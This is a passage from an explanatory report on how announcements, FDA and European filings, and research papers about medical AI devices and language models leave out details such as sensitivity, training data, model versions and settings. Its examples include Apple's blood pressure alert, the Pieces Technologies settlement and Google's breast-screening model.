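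To its credit, Apple reported the numbers of training and clinical study participants separately, named the people who shouldn't use the feature and told anyone who got an alert to check it with a blood pressure cuff for seven days. But the website Gadgets & Wearables wrote that the feature "underwent testing on more than 100,000 individuals", which counts the training data as test data and makes the evidence look about 50 times as large. Medical Economics (2025), a magazine for doctors, did better. The day after the release, it highlighted the study design, sensitivity and specificity as details that still mattered.

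### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, then based in the Dallas area, sold software that uses generative AI to summarise a hospital patient's condition and treatment for staff. Such software can hallucinate, meaning it writes something the patient's record doesn't support. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000. These two limits are equal, so the claims differ only in what "critical" and "severe" mean.

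Pieces Technologies' claim that its severe error rate is below one in 100,000 can't be checked without several other facts. Readers need to know whether the rate is per summary or per sentence. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. A per-summary rate would allow about 54 severe errors among them, and a per-sentence rate would allow many more. Readers also need to know who looked for errors and in how many summaries. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors.

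In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. In a statement carried by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. Pieces said the agreement covered only how it reported hallucination rates, didn't mention safety and included no financial penalty. It added that it had spent several years developing a system for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry had no common one. That may well be true, and it is a reason to publish the definitions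 next to the hallucination rate.

Paxton's release first describes the agreement as one that "resolves allegations", but the next paragraph states that the investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims". The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance. Under the state law reproduced in FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, signing such an assurance is not an admission of a violation, though breaking it later counts as evidence of one. Neither side published a corrected rate with the announcement, so a hospital reading both statements wouldn't know how often the software made serious mistakes.

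According to the attorney general, Pieces must now give correct information about its products' accuracy and make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the products. The company said the agreement would last five years, though Texas could end it after one year on request. Dallas Innovates reported in *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* that Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025 and used its technology in a new product.

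### Why details go missing

Several reasons for leaving details out are plausible, but the evidence for them here is indirect because it comes from comparing documents rather than asking the people who wrote them.

Lack of space is the weakest explanation for these omissions. Apple's release has 14 footnotes and mentions strap colours and the recycled content of the watch case. NIH could have named GPT-4V in the first sentence by adding one word. Lack of space is a more plausible explanation for omissions from an abstract with a strict word limit.

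Writing for lay readers helps explain why announcements leave out technical terms. NIH probably wrote "AI model" because few people outside the field would recognise GPT-4V, and it explained the name when it finally used it. But a lay audience is a weaker reason to leave out results, since "It alerts about four in ten people who have high blood pressure" is easier to understand than "advanced machine learning".

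Trade secrecy explains one gap well, the missing training data for OpenAI's models. NIH and Microsoft's researchers couldn't publish what OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Secrecy doesn't explain what Apple left out of its release about the blood pressure feature, because Apple had already put the model type, the number of people in each training group and the sensitivity in a document written for publication. The source of the data wasn't secret either. In the same release, Apple named the Apple Heart and Movement Study as the source for its sleep score, but described the source for the blood pressure feature only as "multiple studies".

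Announcements sometimes leave out details because their writers don't know them. NIH's press office couldn't have found the exact version of GPT-4V in the paper, because Jin and colleagues don't report it. A hospital that repeated Pieces' error rate would have relied on the company's own definitions and counts. In such cases, a press office can provide more detail only if it can get it from the researchers or the supplier.

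Self-interest could also explain why Apple left out sensitivity and Microsoft left out the cost of its best setup. But Microsoft left out the evidence against memorisation too, which would have helped its case, and NIH left out the number that best supported its warning, so some of these omissions look more like habit than strategy.

Even articles that warn about hype leave out the same facts. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we should use caution when reporting on AI in medicine* says a DeepMind system recommended the right referral for eye disease "with 94 percent accuracy", but gives no model version or comparison group. ICT&health's *ChatGPT outperformed doctors again* (2024), an article on the pitfalls of reporting AI progress, reports that ChatGPT alone diagnosed cases with 90% accuracy. It identifies the system as "ChatGPT Plus", a paid subscription rather than a model,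 and doesn't give the number of cases.

### How to check an announcement

These steps would have caught most of the problems above, and for a single announcement they shouldn't take long:

1. Search the whole text for the model's name and version, including captions and footnotes. NIH's caption and Apple's footnote both held facts that were missing from the opening paragraphs.
2. Find the paper or device summary and check that it describes the same system. For a device sold in the US, search FDA's database by product and company name.
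3. Match each number to the setup that produced it. If an announcement claims high accuracy and low cost, look for one row of results that has both.
4. Separate the people whose data trained the model from the people it was tested on. Then check how many in the training group had the diagnosis or measurement that the model was meant to learn.
5. Look for the sensitivity and specificity, or the counts behind them. Treat "will not detect all cases" as a missing number.
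6. Find out who the comparison group were, what they were allowed to consult and whether the difference could be due to chance.
7. For an error rate, ask what counts as an error, what the rate is a share of, and who checked how many cases.
8. If a fact is still missing, ask the researchers or the company for it. If they don't supply it, write "not disclosed" and don't guess.

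## What do regulators and the public see about authorised devices?

The device summary for Apple's blood pressure alert gave the sensitivity, which the press release left out. Many other summaries give no sensitivity, and some don't mention AI at all. But a summary is only the public part of a much larger file, so FDA knows more about a device than outsiders can check.

### How the 510(k) route works

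Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure called a 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. According to FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, the manufacturer uses this comparison to demonstrate that the new device is safe and effective.

The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ if the manufacturer's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and if the differences don't raise new kinds of questions about safety. Suppose a company builds a neural network that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. It could choose as its predicate an earlier program that does the same task, run its own program on several hundred stored scans, and show that the sensitivity and specificity are about as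 good. It wouldn't normally have to show that patients did better.

A new type of device has no predicate, so it cannot use the 510(k) route. Low- and moderate-risk devices can go through De Novo review instead, while high-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route. Few AI devices take either route. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) counted 168 devices that FDA authorised in 2024, of which 159 went through a 510(k) and nine through De Novo review. The median review time was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo.

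The amount of testing behind a 510(k) clearance varies. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6% of orthopaedic AI devices had a formal clinical trial and 68.6% had an analysis of existing clinical data. The other 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate device. Four of the seven devices that went through a "special" 510(k), a shorter review for changes to a manufacturer's own device, had no reported clinical testing. That may be reasonable when the change is small, but readers cannot verify the size of the change from the summary.

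### The confidential submission and the public summary

The submission is a long document, with some sections filling one page and others 50 or more, according to FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. Under *Confidentiality of information*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), FDA will publicly confirm that a submission exists once the device is on the market, but this does not mean publishing the file.

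The public normally gets the summary. eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* requires it to let a reader understand why FDA found the device substantially equivalent. A summary could arguably meet this requirement without describing the training data, because its purpose is to explain a comparison between two devices.

A manufacturer can also file a "statement" instead of a summary, promising to send the submission to anyone who asks in writing. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Content and format of a 510(k) statement*, the copy includes any adverse information but leaves out patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company could well regard the details of its model and training data as trade secrets.

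FDA rarely publishes its own account of a decision. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) list the kinds of document FDA posts, including decision summaries for De Novo devices and summaries of safety and effectiveness data for devices with premarket approval. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an official FDA document setting out the decision and its evidence for only 46 of 903 AI devices. For most of the others, the public depends on what the manufacturer chose to write.

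If a summary doesn't mention the training data, FDA may have read a detailed description of the data or received none, and an audit of summaries can't distinguish the two cases. The audits are therefore good evidence of what doctors, hospitals and researchers can check, but not of how carefully FDA reviewed a device.

### What the summaries leave out

The largest count of model types comes from *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, in which Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues examined the public files of 1,016 devices. Of these files, 567 (55.8%) mentioned "machine learning", "deep learning" or "convolutional neural network", 291 (28.6%) used only basic AI terms, and 158 (15.6%) gave no detail about AI. Someone who read one of those 158 files might not realise that the device used AI unless they knew it was on FDA's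 list of AI devices.

The share of files that identify the type of model is probably lower than 55.8%. Loganathan and colleagues treat all three terms as specific information about the algorithm, but "machine learning" covers everything from a regression to a deep neural network. They don't give separate counts for the three terms.

They also give the cut-off date as May 2025 in their methods but December 2024 in their results. December 2024 is more likely to be right, because *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the total at over 1,247 by mid-2025.

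An earlier audit looked at more facts. It covered the 691 AI devices that FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, and found that 323 summaries (46.7%) didn't report the design of the study behind the device. Only 166 (24.0%) gave the sensitivity. The audit's percentages need some care:

- The number of summaries without a sample size is 385 in the paper's list of key points and 368 in its abstract and results. The percentage printed beside both is 53.3%, which fits 368.
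- The abstract calls this the "training" sample size. The results section describes it as the size of the studies used to assess the devices, with a median of 300. It shouldn't be quoted as the share of devices that hide how much training data they used.
- Six devices had data from a randomised trial, which the paper gives as 1.6%. That is the share of the 368 devices with a reported study design. As a share of all 691 devices, it is 0.9%.

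The table compares the main results. Almarie and colleagues quote the figure from the review of 692 devices, which Muralidharan and others published in 2024.

| Fact in the public file | Devices audited | Authorised | Files that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, deep learning or a convolutional network | 1,016 | To December 2024 | 567 (55.8%) |
| Design of the study | 691 | 1995 to July 2023 | 368 (53.3%) |
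| Sample size | 691 | 1995 to July 2023 | 323 (46.7%) |
| A clinical performance study | 903 | 1995 to August 2024 | 505 (55.9%) |
| Sensitivity | 691 | 1995 to July 2023 | 166 (24.0%) |
| Sensitivity | 168 | 2024 only | 54 (32.1%) |
| Race or ethnicity of test patients | 692 | 1995 to 2023 | 3.6% |
| Race or ethnicity | 168 | 2024 only | 26 (15.5%) |
| Sex, race or ethnicity | 168 | 2024 only | 77 (45.8%) |

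### Why the figures differ

Some of the differences are real changes over time. Reporting of race or ethnicity rose from 3.6% of devices authorised up to 2023 to 15.5% of those authorised in 2024. The 691-device audit supports the lower figure. It found "demographic" information for 31 devices (4.5%), which seems to refer to race and ethnicity because the audit sorts all 31 by their share of patients from minority groups. Different teams did the counting, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

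Other differences come from definitions. Almarie and colleagues write in their abstract that 15.5% of devices "provided demographic data", but this figure is for race or ethnicity, and it triples if sex is also counted. They also write in their discussion that less than a fifth of devices gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, although the share in their results is 29.2%.

Sensitivity doesn't apply to every device, which lowers the number of summaries that report it. The FDA's list includes scanners that use AI to sharpen images and programs that outline organs before radiotherapy. Neither is meant to detect or diagnose disease, so their summaries may be complete without a sensitivity figure. A fairer audit would count only devices that detect or diagnose something.

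The results depend even more on where the researchers looked. Fewer than 2% of the 692 devices were linked to a peer-reviewed study of their performance. The audit of 691 devices, which covers almost the same list, found published research for 39.4%. The second team searched the medical literature by device and manufacturer, which probably explains most of the difference. A buyer who spent a few hours searching could therefore find evidence for many devices whose summaries don't cite any.

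FDA's threshold for calling a device AI-enabled is also unclear, according to Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, who doubt whether some devices belong on the list. Some of the 158 files with no detail about AI may describe products in which AI plays a very small part.

### Three devices tested on patients' outcomes

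Most of the studies in these files measure accuracy. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and something like workflow in three. Only three trials had a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, as their main outcome.

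The title is stronger than the method allows. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in FDA's summary pages, and some of those pages weren't available in full. An automated search of PubMed for device names and outcomes may have caught some of the rest. A trial that the summary didn't link to, or that began after FDA cleared the device, could still have been missed. They also included trials whether or not anyone had published results, so the three trials aren't necessarily three finished tests. (They describe all 34 as prospective, but their own table lists four as retrospective.)

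This search therefore traced such a trial for three devices, though the true number is probably higher. It would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that most AI devices go on sale without public evidence of their effect on patients' health. Conventional devices have evidence gaps too, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge, and their study had no comparison group of other devices.

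### Europe publishes less

To sell a device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark. An independent body first checks the manufacturer's evidence for riskier devices, while manufacturers certify devices in the lowest-risk classes themselves. Matthews, McGenity and colleagues (2024), in *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, found 26 AI products for analysing tissue images on the European and British markets. Manufacturers had self-certified 24 of them.

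No European audit is directly comparable with the American ones, because the clinical evidence that EU law requires for a CE mark isn't public. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), who explain this lack of access in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched the literature instead. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 radiology products in March 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. For 31% of the 173, at least one paper went beyond accuracy and examined effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. This result doesn't conflict with the three devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, because their category was much narrower.

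The closest European equivalent is *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, in which Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored 14 radiology products in class IIb (medium-to-high risk). They looked for answers to 55 questions about each product on the company's website, in open-access papers with a company co-author, and in the EU's device database, EUDAMED. The median score was 29.1% of the available points, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Seven products had a public summary of the machine-learning method, five had some public information on where the training data came from, and seven had no public information about the training data.

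Fourteen products are a small sample, and one researcher did all the scoring. The researcher spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, so a longer search might have found more information. Fehr and colleagues argue that this time limit is realistic, since few people would spend hours looking. They also couldn't tell whether the documents described the latest version of the software.

Only four of the 14 products were in EUDAMED in January 2023, and none of the four entries described how the company had developed or tested the device. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) describes the database as not yet filled and presents FDA's public files as the better model. Researchers could compile the American figures, which look bad, because FDA publishes these files.

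### How old evidence supports new devices

A predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device. Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 devices cleared through a 510(k) in 2024. These devices used 141 different predicates, 137 of which had also been cleared through a 510(k). The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and the oldest dated from 2006. Fifty of the predicates (35%) weren't on FDA's list of AI devices, so many AI products entered the market by comparison with conventional technology.

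Small losses in performance could add up from one device to the next. Suppose reviewers accept a new device if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If the first device has a sensitivity of 90% and each later one is two points below its predicate, the fifth later device would have a sensitivity of 80%, even though every device passed its comparison. FDA doesn't apply a fixed margin like this, and a manufacturer's own tests can interrupt the decline by showing how well the new device works in absolute terms.

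Almarie and colleagues documented the chains but didn't test whether they make devices worse. A test would have to trace a chain back to its first device and compare performance at each step on the same patients. The summaries would be little help, since only a third of those from 2024 reported sensitivity.

Public summaries that lack detail are probably a bigger problem for competitors than for FDA. When a company names a rival's product as its predicate, FDA can read the rival's full submission, but the company may have to work out what its device must match from the public summary alone.

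### What adverse-event reports contain

Once a device is on sale, FDA relies partly on reports of problems to monitor it. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

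The AI reports were often incomplete. None included the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with 22% for other devices) and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). Babic and colleagues write that 73% of the AI reports omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, but their counts (610 of 943) give 65%. FDA may hold some details that the public database leaves out.

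Two kinds of product account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. This doesn't make them dangerous. Their manufacturers may simply be more careful about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a rate. (The paper also puts more than 98% of the reports down to fewer than five devices. Its own table doesn't support that, since the four largest product categories add up to 82%.)

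The categories can also mislead. Both reports classed as deaths involved the glucose monitor, and neither indicated that the device had caused the death. In another case, software for assessing blood flow to the heart gave a false negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed the case as an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

These findings don't show how often a report identifies the model version, which wasn't among the four fields that Babic and colleagues checked for missing entries. The version matters because the software changes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had had software-version updates. Of the 168 devices from 2024, 28 had a predetermined change control plan for future updates. If reports of missed cancers rise after an update, investigators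 need to know the version to connect the rise to the update. They could ask the manufacturer, but Babic and colleagues quote reports in which the manufacturer had tried several times to contact the user and got no reply.

A complete report would still miss some of the errors that matter most. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have the disease. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because some patients with an 80% chance of disease will be healthy. The error becomes clear only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes. FDA's system collects reports about individual events, so a badly calibrated model could keep giving wrong risks without anyone filing a report.

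### Recalls and missing studies

Researchers can use recalls to test whether devices with poor public evidence are more likely to be unsafe. Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%).

| Clinical performance study in the public file | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

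The raw difference is large, but the kind of device may explain much of it. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Hardware can fail in ways unrelated to AI. The recalls in the 691-device audit included one for low battery life, several for faulty locking mechanisms and two for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Software problems still accounted for 85 of that audit's 113 recalls, though the software at fault wasn't always the AI model.

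Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing study information had a recall rate about 1.4 times that of devices with a study, after adjusting for hardware and other characteristics. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true ratio, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no increase. They nevertheless present missing information as one of the most significant factors in recall risk, partly because they counted an 80% probability of an increase as enough evidence.

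*PROACTIVE-AI*, which describes a tool for predicting recalls, cites earlier work by Lee and others that found more recalls per device when no clinical validation was reported. This finding gives some support for a link, but Lee and others drew their 950 devices from the same FDA list, so the two studies overlap heavily and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Neither shows that publishing more would prevent recalls, because a company that tests its device thoroughly may have both a fuller summary and a better product.

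### What authorities abroad can see

US clearance matters outside the US too. Companies based elsewhere obtained 97 of the 168 US authorisations in 2024. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe FDA clearance as a de facto passport for selling a device in other countries, including poorer ones that can't review AI themselves. That is plausible, but they don't measure how many foreign authorities rely on the FDA or how those authorities do so.

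Their main example is also weak. They write that hospitals in several countries adopted IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, after the FDA had cleared it, but they cite no FDA record of a clearance. As evidence, they report that its recommendations matched doctors' decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. Low agreement might mean that the system was wrong, or that local practice differed from the practice it was trained on.

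An authority that relies on a US clearance can read the same summaries, adverse-event reports and recall notices as anyone else. It would see the confidential submission only if FDA shared it under an agreement or the manufacturer supplied it. Other regulators' databases wouldn't fill many gaps. Ong and colleagues reviewed 20 of them as of May 2025 and found that very few, such as those of FDA and Japan's PMDA, published the clinical studies behind a device. Some of the databases weren't public at all. Devices can also have different names in different countries. When Ong's team found a study of an earlier version of a device, they often couldn't tell how far it applied to the version on sale.

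For a foreign authority, the missing facts about patients may matter most. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 23 took place only in the US. Fehr and colleagues give an example of useful disclosure. According to the published material on Transpara, a program that helps radiologists find breast cancer, Western populations were overrepresented in its training data, which might explain its lower performance in an Asian setting. An authority in Asia that read this would know to ask for local test results, but most of the other products had no comparable disclosure.

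An authority that does its own review can learn more, and can publish more, as PMDA did for Apple's blood pressure alert.

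## How do missing details stop others from reproducing a result?

Researchers reproduce a result by running the same method on the same data to see whether they get the same answer, and replicate it by using new data. Both require knowing what the first team did. If the answers differ and the paper was vague, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the second team ran a different experiment.

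Authors can leave out who was in the study, how they prepared the records, which model they ran, or what prompt and settings they used. Even a fully described result can become impossible to repeat if a company later changes or withdraws the model.

### Finding the same patients again

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested whether a study's written description is enough to reconstruct its patient group. They used MIMIC-III, a database open to researchers that covers over 50,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They chose 28 published studies that had used this database or its predecessor to predict which patients would die. Since the records were available, any large mismatch between the reconstructed and original groups would probably come from the descriptions.

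The 28 studies contained 38 experiments. For each experiment, Johnson and colleagues applied the published rules for selecting patients and counted how many qualified. They report that their count differed from the published one by at least 25% in half of the experiments, although their tables show this in 17 of 38, slightly less than half. Seven of the 38 were almost certain to match, because four used a fixed public file of 4,000 patients and three drew a random sample of a stated size. Among the other 31, the counts differed by at least 25% in more than half.

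These are some of the individual results:

| Patients, as the paper described them | Number in the paper | Number in the rebuild | Deaths in the paper | Deaths in the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with more than six notes, over 100 words in all | 10,202 | 21,969 | Not given | 13.5% |
| Patients with a code for acute kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Adults with one hospital admission (deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital) | 31,244 | 29,572 | 3.7% | 16.4% |
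| First stays with certain measurements (deaths within 30 days of leaving intensive care) | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |

In the third row, the patient counts are similar but the death rates differ widely. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the original researchers excluded patients who died in hospital, since those patients never went home. This exclusion may have seemed too obvious to report.

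They call the group in the fourth row one of the most faithfully rebuilt, and credit a PhD thesis that described the original group in full. The rebuilt group's size is within about 6% of the original, but the original death rate is more than twice the rebuilt one. The two groups therefore either contain different patients or count deaths differently, so a similar number of patients doesn't show that the same people were selected.

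Many of the missing details were small. Papers didn't state the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counted as an adult, or whether a patient's second stay counted. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean patients in a particular unit or patients under a particular team, and these groups differed because some patients were in one unit but under another unit's team. Johnson and colleagues found "at least 1 heart rate observation" much easier to apply than excluding patients with "missing data".

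Results also depend on how researchers turn the records into inputs for a model. Johnson and colleagues trained two standard models on their own simple set of measurements. Logistic regression did at least as well as the best published model in 64% of comparisons, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. This suggests that some of the differences between published scores come from data preparation rather than better algorithms. The comparison is rough, though, because the patient groups often didn't match and many of the original researchers had predicted deaths only as a side check on other work.

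Only three of the 28 papers came with open code. Johnson and colleagues chose not to contact the papers' authors, who could probably have cleared up many of the mismatches, and the two versions of the database differ slightly. Other features of the study understate the problem. The team dropped two studies whose selection rules it couldn't rebuild, and its members had helped create MIMIC-III, so other researchers would probably have done worse.

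### One score, twelve possible systems

A paper can describe its patients or questions clearly but leave unclear which large language model system answered them. Suppose a paper reports that a model got 80 of 100 medical questions right. It names a product that had three snapshots at the time, calls the temperature "low", which could mean 0 or 0.2, and mentions two prompts without saying which one produced the score. Anyone repeating the work faces 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible systems, or 24 if the paper also doesn't say whether the model was used through the chat website or the API.

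Suppose someone repeating the study picks one of the 12 versions and scores 75%. The original score was 80% on 100 cases, which has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or about 8 percentage points, so the first system's true accuracy could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether the five-point drop is due to chance or to a different version.

If the repeat test used 100 new questions, its score has its own margin of error, and the margin for the difference between the two scores is nearly 12 points. Each test would need about 530 questions before a five-point gap could be distinguished from chance.

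Using the same 100 questions helps, because luck in choosing the questions can't explain a difference between the two scores. Anyone repeating the test can also compare the two runs question by question, but only if the original researchers published every answer. Suppose five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. If ten changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the figure would be about 30%. The second score is 75% in both cases, but the first pattern is much better evidence that something in the system changed.

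Running all 12 systems and keeping the closest match gives only weak evidence of which one the original study used. Suppose every system has a true accuracy of 75%. Each then has about a 15% chance of scoring 80% or more by luck, and if their scores are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Real scores on the same questions would tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that figure, but the match would still be weak evidence.

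When a model runs on a company's servers, even a complete description of the study may not be enough to reproduce the result, because the company can change the model or retire the version that was tested. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can save every output with its date so that others can at least score the answers again.

There is little recent evidence on whether language models give consistent results when medical queries are repeated. In their 2026 review of tumour-board studies, Konzmann and colleagues cite two studies that gave a model the same queries more than once. In one, of 362 breast cancer patients, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent. In the other, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. Konzmann and colleagues suggest that stability varies between models. That may be right, but the studies also used different patients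 and tasks, which could also explain the difference.

A model's recommendations for individual patients can change between runs without changing its overall score, because it may get one patient wrong that it previously got right and another right that it previously got wrong. A paper that reports only the overall score would then look reproducible even though many of the recommendations had changed.

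Neither test shows whether a product gives the same results six months later. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same questions with the same settings months apart and record the snapshot each time. The review does cite evidence that the version affects results. Agreement with breast cancer specialists improved significantly when researchers moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Across the 11 breast cancer studies in the review, agreement between the models and the doctors ranged from 16% to 94%. Konzmann and colleagues attribute this to differences in model generation, prompts and study quality, and warn that unreported settings may explain part of the variation in performance. Unless studies report those settings, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed.

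### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

The best-known argument over reproducibility in medical AI concerns a model that its developers described at length but didn't release. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., January 2020) presented a Google system for reading mammograms. It reported a false-positive rate lower than that of human readers, by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 points on British data. The study made headlines at BBC News, CBC and CNBC, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, published by UHN, the Toronto hospital network where some of the study's critics worked.

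McKinney and colleagues didn't publish the training code. They wrote that the code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They said their supplement gave enough detail for others to repeat the work with other software.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The system combined three neural networks, which looked at single lesions, whole breasts and whole cases. The critics searched the paper for the basic settings that someone would need to train each one:

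| Setting | What it controls | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each adjustment during training | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Learning rate schedule | How that size changes over time | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimiser | The rule for making adjustments | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| Momentum | How far earlier adjustments carry over | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
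| Batch size | Number of examples per adjustment | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs | Length of training | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. The paper also lacked the settings for data augmentation, the random changes (such as rotating or cropping) that developers make to training images. These settings can affect performance considerably, so two teams could follow the same text and end up with different models.

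Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued that a written description can't replace code, because small details in the code can have large effects. They said Google could have released the code even if it wouldn't run elsewhere, along with small artificial examples to show how it worked. If the images had to stay private, it could have published the model's predictions and the correct answer for each case. Without such material, they wrote, Google's paper became the "promotion of a closed technology".

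McKinney and colleagues responded in the same issue of *Nature*. In their reply they made several points:

- Any researcher could apply for access to the British images, which came from a database called OPTIMAM that Google had helped to fund. Another group had already published results using it.
- The American images belonged to a hospital system. Its ethics board had approved sharing them with one trusted partner, and Google had no right to pass them on.
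- Much of the code was already public, because the system was built on open-source components. The rest mainly moved data around and ran the training on Google's own computers, and had "scant scientific value" for others.
- Regulators would probably treat the finished model as a medical device, and people might misuse a freely available copy. Liability was unsettled, and the development of such products had to remain commercially sustainable.
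- Attackers might be able to extract information about patients from a model's learned parameters.

They also thanked the critics for pointing out the missing settings and published them in an addendum, with more detail on augmentation.

The addendum was a clear improvement, and it shows that neither privacy nor trade secrecy had required the omission. The reply is convincing on the American images but weaker on the code, because outsiders can't confirm that unpublished code is unimportant. The risk of misuse is a reason not to put the model on a public website, but a few independent researchers could still test it under supervision. McKinney and colleagues didn't respond to the suggestion that they publish the predictions and correct answers, which would have addressed most of their objections.

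*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of version 1.2 of the system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%.

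This large replication on new patients makes it more credible that the system can match specialists. It doesn't reproduce the 2020 result, because it tested version 1.2, which has a different architecture from the original version 1.0. It also wasn't independent, since Google staff carried it out with health service and university partners.

Anyone repeating the study would also need to know its reference standard. The sensitivity of 54.1% is based on every cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram, including many that no human reader had noticed at the time. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found at that screening, the sensitivity was 91.3%. Someone who knew the version and had all the images, but didn't know the follow-up period, could get a figure 37 percentage points away from the published one.

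Another detail needed to reproduce a result is the threshold above which a breast-screening system recommends recalling a woman for more tests. Kelly and colleagues ran one such system in the background at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. At one of the two services, it would at first have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the system's figure for the rest of the study was 6.7%. The mix of women varied from week to week, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. But the model was the same throughout, so the name "version 1.2" doesn't fully identify the system. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer chose a threshold using 10,000 cases from each centre, which someone repeating the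 study without local cases couldn't do.

Outside researchers can still apply for the images, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that approval takes two to 12 weeks. HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that the work will inform EDITH, a planned British trial that will compare several AI tools at 30 sites.

### Data leakage

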